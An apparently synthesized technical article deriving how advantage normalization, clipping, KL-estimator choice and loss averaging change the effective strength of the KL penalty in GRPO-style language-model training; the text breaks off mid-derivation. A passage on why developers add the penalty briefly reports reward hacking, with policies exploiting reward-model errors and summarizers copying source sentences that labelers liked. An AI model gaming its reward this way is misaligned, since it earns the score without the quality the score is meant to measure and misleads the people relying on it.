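# How advantage normalization, clipping and loss averaging change the strength of KL regularization in language-model training

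## The KL penalty, the reference model and what effective strength means

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve a language model after pretraining on large amounts of text. The model generates answers, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

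The strength of the KL penalty depends on more than the β set in the configuration file. Training code also rescales rewards, cuts off some gradients and averages over tokens in one of several ways, and each operation can shift the balance between reward and penalty while β stays the same. Two runs with the same β may therefore differ considerably in how strongly they keep the model close to its frozen copy. This matters for comparing published recipes, and it matters more if someone is relying on the penalty to preserve a model's earlier safety training.

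### From prompt to gradient

Training starts with a prompt x, such as a math problem. The model, called the policy and written π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It generates the response y by sampling one token at a time until the response is complete. The whole response then receives a reward r(x, y). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. For math and code, it often comes from a program that checks the answer and returns 1 or 0.

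The optimizer cannot differentiate through a checker or through sampling. Policy-gradient methods instead compute the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is easy to obtain, and multiply it by a weight that depends on the reward. A positive weight makes the response more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Raw rewards work as weights but give noisy updates. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, subtracting it reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. If two of ten responses to a problem are correct, the average reward is 0.2, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.8 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.2.

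### The penalized objective and its optimum

With the penalty included, training tries to maximize

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the frozen copy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the two usual choices: the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, or the pretrained base model. The divergence is an average over the trained model's own responses:

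KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y sampled from π_θ.

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and large when the trained model often produces responses that are improbable under the reference model. It is measured in nats. A divergence of 10 nats over a whole response means that the trained model's responses are typically e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable under the trained model as under the reference. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence from sampled tokens with one of three formulas, known as k1, k2 and k3.

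If the policy could take any shape at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Lambert rearranges the objective for a single prompt into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π_θ‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best available move is to make the second term zero by setting π_θ equal to π*. For β above zero the solution is also unique, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes, because the objective is strictly concave.

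The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted toward higher-reward responses. When β is very large, it is almost the same as the reference. As β approaches zero, probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference could already produce, because a response with zero reference probability stays at zero for every β. Two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds from the reference.

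A small case shows the size of the tilt. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the plain objective with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference answers a problem correctly with probability 0.2, and β = 0.5. Correct responses then gain a factor of exp(1/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.39, while wrong ones gain a factor of exp(0) = 1. The optimal probability of a correct answer is

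(0.2 × 7.39) / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.478 / 2.278 ≈ 0.65.

Training to the optimum would thus raise accuracy on this problem from 20% to 65%. At this β, moving further from the reference to correct any more of the remaining errors would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward.

### Why developers add the penalty

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of the method at OpenAI, gives several reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the model's outputs varied and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In the experiments on writing style, it was also part of the task, because labelers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Staying near the reference model keeps the text fluent because the reference already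 writes fluently.

Textbooks tend to present the KL penalty mainly as a guard against reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without the quality the score is supposed to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a reward model has errors, and a policy that maximizes its output alone may exploit them. Lambert describes models that, when optimization fails, repeat text, suddenly switch languages or produce strings of special characters. The penalty limits this kind of failure but cannot repair a reward that measures the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers with β = 0.1 on news articles and β = 0.03 on Reddit posts, and the models copied whole sentences from the source 98% and 71% of the time, respectively. Labelers liked the copies, possibly because copying is quick to check.

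When a program checks the answers, there is no reward model to exploit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets β to zero for this reason, which also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would need. According to Lambert, many training setups for reasoning models now do the same. The argument is sound for reward hacking that exploits reward-model errors, but it doesn't address the other reason for staying close to the reference model, which is to preserve what the model learned earlier.

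The evidence that the KL penalty preserves a model's existing abilities is weaker than the wording in papers suggests. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) calls the KL term critical to preserving the base model's capabilities, but reports that removing it made little difference. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 53.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it. Those benchmarks test the skill that training was improving, so the scores are weak evidence about whether other abilities survived. In a more relevant result that Lambert recounts, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that the loss of old skills across many fine-tuned models closely tracked distance from the starting model (R² = 0.96). But they measured distance in the opposite direction from the penalty, as KL(π_ref‖π_θ) with the starting model as the reference. They also found that reinforcement learning tends to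 keep the model close to its starting point by itself, because it learns from responses the model already produces. Staying close may well preserve old skills, even if the penalty isn't what keeps the model close.

Developers hope to preserve earlier safety training, among other things. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on how far a safety score can drift from the reference model's under the penalized objective.

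### The GRPO objective, term by term

Most of the recent work on reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method as a cheaper relative of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to supply the baseline. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G responses o₁, …, o_G to each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The objective is

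J = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·Dᵢₜ } ],

where i counts responses and t counts the tokens within a response.

Aᵢ is the advantage, (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) over the group, and it is the same for every token in the response. Subtracting the mean is the familiar baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation is an extra step that scales the reward term but not Dᵢₜ. In the group with two correct answers out of ten, the standard deviation is 0.4, so the division changes the advantages from 0.8 and −0.2 to 2 and −0.5.

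The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the token's probability under the current model with its probability under the old policy, the recent copy that generated the batch. The old policy is replaced every few updates, while the reference model usually stays fixed for the whole run. (An iterative version in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round, so the penalty measures distance from a more recent model.) Together, the min and the clip remove the reward term's gradient for a token once its probability rises above 1+ε times its old value if the advantage is positive, or falls below 1−ε times its old value if the advantage is negative. The KL penalty is outside the min, so it still acts on that token.

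The penalty for one token, Dᵢₜ, is given by the k3 formula u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref/π_θ for that token. PPO implementations traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages. GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, so dividing by the standard deviation to normalize advantages does not rescale the penalty.

The remaining parts of the objective are averages. Dividing by |oᵢ|, the number of tokens in the response, gives a token in a 1,000-token answer a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. The factor 1/G and the outer expectation then average over responses and prompts, a step that training libraries implement differently. Unlike the advantage and the clip, the length divisor and the batch average don't change the balance between reward and penalty on a single token, because they scale both equally. They change how much each token contributes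 to the total. If long responses account for most of the drift from the reference model, giving them less weight also weakens the total penalty relative to the total reward.

### Nominal, effective and realized

The coefficient that someone writes in the configuration file is the nominal coefficient. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, with 64 responses per question.

The effective coefficient is the value of β that would give the same balance of reward and penalty in the plain objective, without normalization. Suppose the code multiplies the reward part of the gradient by a and the penalty part by b. The update then points in the same direction as one from the plain objective with coefficient β·b/a. If b/a varies across prompts, the effective coefficient does too, even though the configured β is fixed.

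Rescaling rewards is the simplest case. Multiply every reward by 10 and the objective becomes 10·E[r] − β·KL, which equals 10 times (E[r] − (β/10)·KL). The outer factor of 10 makes the gradient longer, much as a higher learning rate would, but does not move the optimum. Multiplying rewards by 10 therefore has the same effect on the solution as dividing β by 10. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the general rule: with reward scale a and penalty coefficient λ, only the ratio λ/a matters. Applied to the problem that the reference solves 20% of the time, it gives these optima:

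| Reward if correct / if wrong | β | Optimal probability of a correct answer | KL from the reference at the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 10 / 0 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 10 / 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

The second and last rows both have a β of 0.5, but the penalty limits accuracy to 65% in one and allows an error rate below one in a hundred million in the other.

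The value of β is uninformative without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by normalizing their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's samples. GRPO instead normalizes rewards within each group of responses, so multiplying all rewards by 10 changes nothing, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note this invariance and show that the policy GRPO converges to differs from the exponential tilt of the plain objective. They also suspect that the reward may dominate the outcome at β = 0.04, then the default in a widely used training library. Under the plain objective with rewards of 1 and 0, a β of 0.04 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁵, about 72 billion, so an answer with a reference probability of one in a million would end up with a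 probability above 0.9999.

Real runs rarely reach the optimum, so their realized KL, the divergence measured during or after training, usually differs from the optimum's. It depends on the effective coefficient, the learning rate, the number of updates and chance. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with the estimated optimum and found a significant gap after two million samples, which more training largely closed. They also found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. The realized KL can also exceed the optimum's. In the table the KL never exceeds 1.61 nats, because the optimum keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers, but a model that collapses onto one phrasing can have a much higher KL at the same accuracy.

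Their remedy was to choose a target KL and let the software adjust β. The controller raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, changing it by at most 2% per update. They set the target at 10 nats for continuations with positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, on passages of about 24 tokens. According to Lambert, most current implementations keep β constant. Some researchers still choose β by the KL it produces. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tuned β during safety training until the measured KL reached a level that preserved the helpfulness reward and kept the variety of outputs roughly constant.

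## Derivations: where the KL term is placed and how it is estimated

Training code can subtract the KL penalty from the reward, as PPO traditionally does, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. In slightly simplified notation, Lambert writes the two versions as

r_total = r − β·KL and L_total = L_PG + β·KL,

where L_PG is the ordinary policy-gradient loss. The formulas look interchangeable, but the same β has different effects in the two places. Placement decides which later steps rescale or remove the penalty. It also decides whether the software differentiates the penalty, and the result of differentiating it depends on which formula estimates the KL.

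### Which steps touch the penalty

A penalty inside the reward becomes part of the advantage, so anything the code does to the advantage it also does to the penalty. A separate loss term misses most of those steps:

| Step | Penalty in the reward | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the baseline | applies | does not apply |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | applies | does not apply |
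| Multiplying by the ratio ρ of current to old probability | applies | does not apply |
| Clipping | applies | does not apply |
| Averaging over tokens and responses | applies | applies |

*DeepSeekMath* puts the KL term in the loss to avoid complicating the advantage calculation. Putting it in the reward complicates that calculation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that each response's penalty then changes the group's mean and standard deviation, and that every token in a response receives the same total penalty, regardless of which tokens caused it.

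### Each placement computes half of a gradient

Let K be an estimate of the KL divergence computed from one sampled token. The parameters θ affect its average in two ways: they set the probabilities inside the formula for K, and they determine how often the model samples each token. The average is Σ π_θ·K over the vocabulary. By the product rule, and because ∇π_θ = π_θ·∇log π_θ,

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K·∇log π_θ].

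For an ordinary reward, E[∇K] would be zero, because a checker's score for a given response doesn't depend on θ. The KL term does depend directly on θ, as *Advantage Matching* notes, so both parts of the gradient can matter.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that each placement of the KL term produces only one of the two parts of the gradient. When the term is in the loss, differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so it yields only E[∇K]. When the term is in the reward, it is a fixed number that multiplies ∇log π_θ, so it yields only E[K·∇log π_θ]. In both cases, the result is correct only if the missing part is zero.

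### k1, k2 and k3

With u = π_ref/π_θ for the sampled token, as before, the three common estimators, which Yao and colleagues credit to a 2020 blog post by John Schulman, are

k1 = −log u,
k2 = ½(log u)²,
k3 = u − 1 − log u.

The expected value of k1 over the model's own samples is the KL divergence by definition. However, single values of k1 vary a lot, and even an average over many samples can be negative, although the true divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes both problems. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. The added term has an expected value of zero because Σ π_θ·(π_ref/π_θ) = Σ π_ref = 1, so k3 has the same expected value as k1, but it is never negative and is usually less noisy. k2 is slightly biased, though close when the two models are similar.

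Those properties concern the value of the estimate, but training uses its gradient, and the estimators rank differently by gradient. The reference model is frozen, so ∇log u = −∇log π_θ, and each estimator is easy to differentiate as a loss.

For k1 the gradient is ∇log π_θ. Its average is Σ π_θ·(∇π_θ/π_θ) = ∇Σ π_θ = ∇1 = 0. A k1 loss term therefore exerts no average pull toward the reference at any β and only adds noise. But because the loss half is zero, the reward half must be the whole gradient. k1 in the reward is exactly right:

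∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E[log(π_θ/π_ref)·∇log π_θ].

The gradient of k2 is −log u·∇log π_θ, which equals log(π_θ/π_ref)·∇log π_θ, the expression just derived. So k2 gives the correct reverse-KL gradient when used as a loss, even though it is a biased estimator of the KL value.

For k3 the gradient is (1 − u)·∇log π_θ. The first term, ∇log π_θ, averages to zero, as it does for k1. The rest averages to −Σ π_θ·(π_ref/π_θ)·∇log π_θ = −Σ π_ref·∇log π_θ, which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ). GRPO's loss term therefore minimizes the forward KL, although its value estimates the reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

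For example, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The gradients below are with respect to the model's log-odds of A, so a positive gradient means that minimizing the penalty makes A less likely, which moves the model toward the reference.

| Estimator | Value on A | Value on B | Average value | Gradient, in the loss | Gradient, in the reward |
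|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −1.099 | 0.335 | 0 | 0.287 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.603 | 0.313 | 0.287 | −0.058 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.901 | 0.335 | 0.400 | −0.113 |

The true reverse KL is 0.335 and its gradient is 0.287. The forward-KL gradient is 0.400. Placing k3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign, which pushes the model further from the reference. This happens because k3 is positive for any mismatch. It penalizes B more than A, although the model already samples B too rarely, and a penalty in the reward makes the sampled token even less likely. k1 avoids this because it is negative on B and so raises B's reward. The gradients from k3 in the reward and k3 in the loss add up to 0.287, so using k3 in both places restores the correct gradient, as Shah and colleagues note for training on fresh samples.

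### The factor λ

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, make the oddity of the k3 loss plain with one extra parameter. Multiply the added zero-average piece by any number λ:

K_λ = −log u + λ·(u − 1).

The average is still KL(π_θ‖π_ref), whatever λ is. λ = 0 gives k1 and λ = 1 gives k3. As a loss, however, the −log u part has zero average gradient, so everything comes from the added piece:

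E[∇K_λ] = λ·∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

In the two-token example, λ = 2 leaves the average value at 0.335 and doubles the gradient to 0.8, just as doubling β would. A negative λ would push the model away from the reference while the logged KL remained correct on average. A correct logged KL is therefore no evidence that the penalty has the intended strength. Schulman's formula includes the added piece to reduce noise, and Tang and Munos call the piece's regularizing effect "completely incidental".

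Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, show that the same formula, k3, corresponds to a generalized KL divergence for distributions that need not sum to one, with u − 1 correcting for total mass. Under this interpretation, k3 is a legitimate design choice, but Tang and Munos call it a bug. The algebra doesn't settle this disagreement, but both groups agree that differentiating k3 directly doesn't give the gradient of KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

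### How hard each estimator pulls on a token

Right after the model generates a batch, ρ = 1 and the gradient for a token is (A − β·pull)·∇log π_θ, where A is the advantage and the pull is 1 − u for k3 or −log u for k2. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) writes out the k3 term for the GRPO objective in this way. The pull depends only on how much likelier the token has become than under the reference:

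| π_θ/π_ref | k3 pull | k2 pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | −99 | −4.6 |
| 1/10 | −9 | −2.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.6 |

For tokens that training has made more likely, the k3 pull stays below 1, so the penalty subtracts less than β from the advantage. In the group with two correct answers out of ten, each correct response has a normalized advantage of 2. With β = 0.04, k3 subtracts less than 0.04 from that 2, however far the token's probability has risen. k2 subtracts 0.18 at a probability ratio of 100, and more as the ratio rises.

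Most of the k3 penalty's force comes from tokens that the reference favors but the trained model rarely produces. Suppose a token has probability 0.1 under the reference and 0.001 under the model. Its average contribution to the pull toward the reference is 0.001 × (−99) = −0.099, which is substantial, but it comes from a very large correction that occurs about once in every thousand samples. A run that never samples the token in that context gets no correction for it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) reduces this dependence on chance by computing the forward KL exactly over the reference's most likely tokens and sampling only for the rest.

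The exponential growth on that side gets worse when u is a ratio for a whole response, because log-ratios add up over tokens. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) had this problem with diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. They switched to k2, which grows only with the square of the log-ratio.

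### Different directions, different optima

Swapping the direction of the KL also changes where training ends up. Tang and Munos give the optimum for the forward-KL version of the objective:

π*(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential tilt of the plain objective has become a fraction. Return to the problem that the reference solves 20% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no normalization, and treat the answer as a single choice:

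| β | Accuracy with KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | Accuracy with KL(π_ref‖π_θ) | Effective coefficient of the forward-KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The last column gives the β that would produce the same accuracy in the plain objective. At β = 0.05, the forward-KL penalty has the same effect as a β more than four times as large in the plain objective. If p is the accuracy, the reward gradient with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), and the forward-KL gradient is β(p − 0.2). As p approaches 1, the reward gradient vanishes but the penalty's gradient stays near 0.8β, so the error rate levels off at about 0.8β, or 4% when β = 0.05. The reverse-KL gradient shrinks along with the reward gradient, so the error rate can fall much further.

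This is consistent with the cap on the k3 pull, because the cap limits the pull on each favored token, while the optimum also depends on the large corrections on neglected ones. In this problem, the neglected answers still appear in one sample out of 25. A real run has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens and contexts that rarely repeat, so it may never sample most of the corrections that the formula relies on. The penalty may then be much weaker in practice than the forward-KL optimum implies.

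### Tests with 100 arms

Tang and Munos checked the algebra on a single choice among 100 options, or arms, with one adjustable score per arm, which is small enough to compute everything exactly. They drew the reference's scores at random and added random noise when a test needed a model far from the reference. They repeated each experiment 100 times, using four samples per gradient estimate except when varying that number.

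The error of each gradient was first measured against the exact reverse-KL gradient. The error of the correct sampled gradient kept falling with more samples, while the errors of the k1 and k3 loss gradients leveled off, as expected of biased estimates.

They then trained on the penalty alone, starting from a policy that differed from the reference. The correct gradient reduced the KL, and the k3 loss reduced it more slowly. With the k1 loss the KL rose, probably because updates that average to zero still move the scores at random.

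In the test closest to real training, each arm had a random reward, and the model started at the reference and was trained to maximize reward minus penalty. With the correct gradient, the model approached the optimum of the plain objective, and larger samples brought it closer. With the k3 loss, it converged toward the forward-KL optimum instead. Its distance to that optimum kept shrinking, while its distance to the optimum of the plain objective leveled off.

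These results confirm the derivations for a single choice. They do not show how much the difference matters in a language model.

### When the direction hardly matters

Near the reference, however, the two directions differ little. If d is the token's log-ratio, log(π_θ/π_ref), the k2 pull is d and the k3 pull is 1 − e^(−d) = d − d²/2 + …. For a token 10% likelier than under the reference, the pulls are 0.095 and 0.091. Tang and Munos also make this point, and in their strongly regularized runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, training with either gradient gave similar reward at a given KL. They suspect that the choice would matter in long reasoning runs, where the model moves further from the reference.

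Even at low KL, the reply doesn't apply to k1 in the loss, which has no average pull at any distance. A low average can also hide large changes on a few tokens. A 1,000-token response with a total log-ratio of 10 nats averages only 0.01 nats per token, but four tokens that had each become ten times more likely would account for 9.2 of the 10 nats. On each of those four tokens, k3 has a pull of 0.9 and k2 has a pull of 2.3.

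### The future terms that a loss omits

So far the model has made a single choice. In a response of T tokens, an early token also affects which later tokens the model writes, and so how far it drifts later on. Let d_t be the log-ratio of token t. The divergence over the whole response is E[Σ_t d_t], and its gradient is

E[(Σ_s d_s)·(Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t))].

Multiplying out gives a product for every pair of positions s and t. Whenever s comes before t, the product averages to zero: d_s is already fixed when the model chooses token t, and ∇log π_θ(y_t) averages to zero over that choice. What remains is

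∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E[Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t)·(d_t + d_{t+1} + … + d_T)].

The correct weight on each token is its own log-ratio, d_t, plus the log-ratios of all later tokens. A k2 loss keeps only d_t, so its gradient is correct for each next-token choice but omits that choice's effect on later tokens.

Suppose a response can open with token A or token B, and the model and the reference both give each a probability of one half. After A, the model continues exactly as the reference would. After B, it diverges from the reference by a total of 2 nats on average. A KL penalty in the loss acts only on the tokens after B, because the two models agree on the opening token and on everything after A. With k1 in the reward, responses that open with B receive an average penalty of 2β, so the model also learns to open with A more often.

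Using k3 in the loss keeps this omission and also changes the direction of the KL from reverse to forward. The code compares next-token probabilities in contexts sampled from the trained model, but the forward KL for whole responses requires contexts sampled from the reference model. The gradient of the k3 loss is therefore not the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π_θ) for whole responses either. Tang and Munos conclude that it doesn't match even part of the gradient of any existing divergence between distributions over whole responses.

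Yao and colleagues propose a third placement. They compute GRPO's normalized advantage from the checker's reward alone, then subtract β times the sum of current and future log-ratios from each token's advantage. This restores the missing terms without dividing them by the standard deviation.

The complete gradient is noisy. In a 1,000-token response with an average log-ratio of 0.01, the log-ratios summed from the first token onward come to about 10 nats. Most of that sum doesn't depend on which first token the model chose, so its effect on the gradient cancels on average and only adds noise. Tang and Munos reduce the noise by dropping past terms or by subtracting the average total of the other responses in the batch. Zhang and Ba argue that the token-by-token loss is the better choice for long reasoning with reliable rewards, even though it doesn't match the plain objective. Their comparison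 on search tasks supports this, but Shah and colleagues' training runs favor k1 in the reward.

Moving a KL penalty from the reward to the loss changes the regularization even if β stays the same. In the reward, with k1, β scales the penalty for all the drift that follows from a token. In the loss, β scales a penalty on each token's own deviation with k2, scales a limited penalty on tokens the model favors more than the reference model does with k3, and has no effect on average with k1. No fixed factor converts β between these settings, because the ratio between them depends on how far the model has moved and where in the response it did so.

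### Samples from the old policy

All of these averages require tokens sampled from the current model, whereas GRPO samples them from the old policy. The ratio ρ corrects for this in the reward term, but the KL term has no such factor. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* cautions that the k3 average no longer estimates either KL when the tokens come from another source.

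If a token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.2 since the batch was sampled, it makes up a tenth of the samples in that context when it should make up a fifth. The penalty therefore gives it half its proper weight, or 1/ρ in general. When k1 is used as a loss, its average gradient is no longer zero but E_old[∇log π_θ], which equals −∇KL(π_old‖π_θ). This gradient does not depend on the reference policy, and minimizing the loss drives the model away from the old policy.

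Zhang and colleagues correct the GRPO term by multiplying k3 by ρ. DeepSeek later adopted a corrected estimator of this kind for its V3.2 model. The factor does more than reweight the samples, provided that the software also differentiates ρ. Since ∇ρ = ρ·∇log π_θ,

∇(ρ·k3) = ρ·(k3 + 1 − u)·∇log π_θ = ρ·log(π_θ/π_ref)·∇log π_θ.

The u in k3 cancels the −u, which leaves the reverse-KL gradient for the token, properly weighted. If the code instead treats ρ as a constant, the gradient is ρ·(1 − u)·∇log π_θ. The weighting is right, but the direction is still that of forward KL, and the cap on favored tokens remains, apart from the factor ρ. Two implementations with the same formula and β can therefore differ if only one of them blocks the gradient through ρ.

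Zhang and Ba make the two repairs separately. They treat ρ as a constant that corrects for old samples, and they multiply k3 by a separate factor, π_θ divided by a frozen copy of itself. That factor always equals 1, so it doesn't change the value, but its gradient is ∇log π_θ, which turns forward KL into reverse KL.

None of these factors restores the future terms. Yao and colleagues stress that the two problems are independent, because the future terms are missing even when every sample is fresh. An exact correction for whole responses would have to multiply the ratios of all their tokens, and Shah and colleagues warn that this product is extremely noisy for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. In practice, implementations apply each token's ratio separately or, for GRPO's KL term, use no ratio, so neither placement gives the exact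 gradient on old samples.

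## Derivations: dividing advantages by their standard deviation

Dividing advantages by their standard deviation rescales a KL penalty in the reward but not one in the loss, so it changes the balance between reward and penalty when the penalty is in the loss. Putting the penalty in the reward leads to a different problem in groups where every response earns the same task reward.

### The effective coefficient is βσ

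Take one prompt and a group large enough that its mean and standard deviation match those of the model's whole output. Let σ be that standard deviation. The code treats σ as a fixed number, and subtracting the mean changes nothing on average, so the reward part of the gradient is ∇E[r]/σ. The loss term adds −β∇D, where D is the penalty. Together they give

(1/σ)·∇E[r] − β·∇D = (1/σ)·(∇E[r] − βσ·∇D).

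The factor outside the brackets changes the length of the update for this prompt. The balance inside the brackets matches that of an objective with the same penalty D, coefficient βσ and no division by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun reach the same expression by asking which policies training would leave unchanged, and they interpret βσ as the effective regularization constant. With k3 in the loss, D behaves like the forward KL, which is a further difference from the plain objective.

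In most reasoning runs, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(p(1−p)). In a group of G responses with k correct, σ = √(k(G−k))/G.

| Success rate or group | σ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Effective coefficient for β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.020 |
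| p = 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.33 | −3.00 | 0.012 |
| p = 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.10 | −9.95 | 0.004 |
| 4 of 8 correct | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.020 |
| 1 of 8 correct | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.013 |

With rewards of 0 and 1, σ never exceeds 0.5, so in large groups the division at least halves the coefficient. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes both the division by σ and the division by response length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that removing the division by σ shrinks advantages by nearly a factor of three in a group of eight with one correct answer, and by up to a factor of ten in groups of 64 to 128. Keeping the old β after this change strengthens the penalty relative to the reward by the same factor.

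### Why the anchor weakens as the model masters a prompt

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the reward part of one group's update:

g = σ·(s̄₊ − s̄₋).

Here s̄₊ is the average of ∇log π_θ over the correct responses, and s̄₋ is the average over the wrong ones. They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. In the group with two correct answers out of ten, the advantages are 2 and −0.5, so the correct responses contribute 2 × 2/10 = 0.4 times s̄₊, and the wrong ones contribute 8 × (−0.5)/10 = −0.4 times s̄₋. The standard deviation σ is also 0.4. Without the division by σ, the advantages are 0.8 and −0.2, and the coefficients become 0.16 and −0.16, which are σ² and −σ².

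The reward's pull weakens as a prompt becomes easy, whether or not advantages are divided by σ. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it falls by a factor of about 25 without the division, in proportion to σ², and by a factor of about 5 with it, in proportion to σ. The penalty depends on how far the model has moved from the reference, and that distance usually grows as accuracy improves. Dividing by σ therefore lets the model move further before the penalty balances the reward, which otherwise happens fairly early.

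The weakening is symmetric about p = 1/2. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time has the same σ as one that it solves 99% of the time, so the penalty is equally weak on both. A developer might well want a weak penalty while the model is learning from rare successes, but it is less clear why anyone would want the penalty to be weakest on prompts where almost no accuracy is left to gain.

### Unanimous groups

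If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every centered reward is zero and so is σ. Vojnovic and Yun define the resulting 0/0 as zero, and code that adds a small constant to the denominator also gives zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, so the group's gradient comes only from the KL loss term, which keeps its full weight β.

This makes the βσ formula misleading near p = 1 if the groups are small. With seven of eight responses correct, the effective coefficient is about a third of β, but with all eight correct, nothing opposes the penalty. The responses in a group are all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, which is 92% at p = 0.99 and G = 8.

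Real training sets contain many such prompts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, measured over 64 attempts per problem. At a group size of 8, 44% of groups would be unanimous, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. At a group size of 64, the figure was still 17%. In their simulation of training on 6,000 prompts, each represented by one adjustable success probability, the share of unanimous groups rose toward one as the prompts were solved.

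To find the average balance, average the identity over all the groups that the model might sample. Given k, the expected value of s̄₊ − s̄₋ is ∇p/(p(1−p)), so the effective coefficient is

β·p(1−p) / E[σ_group],

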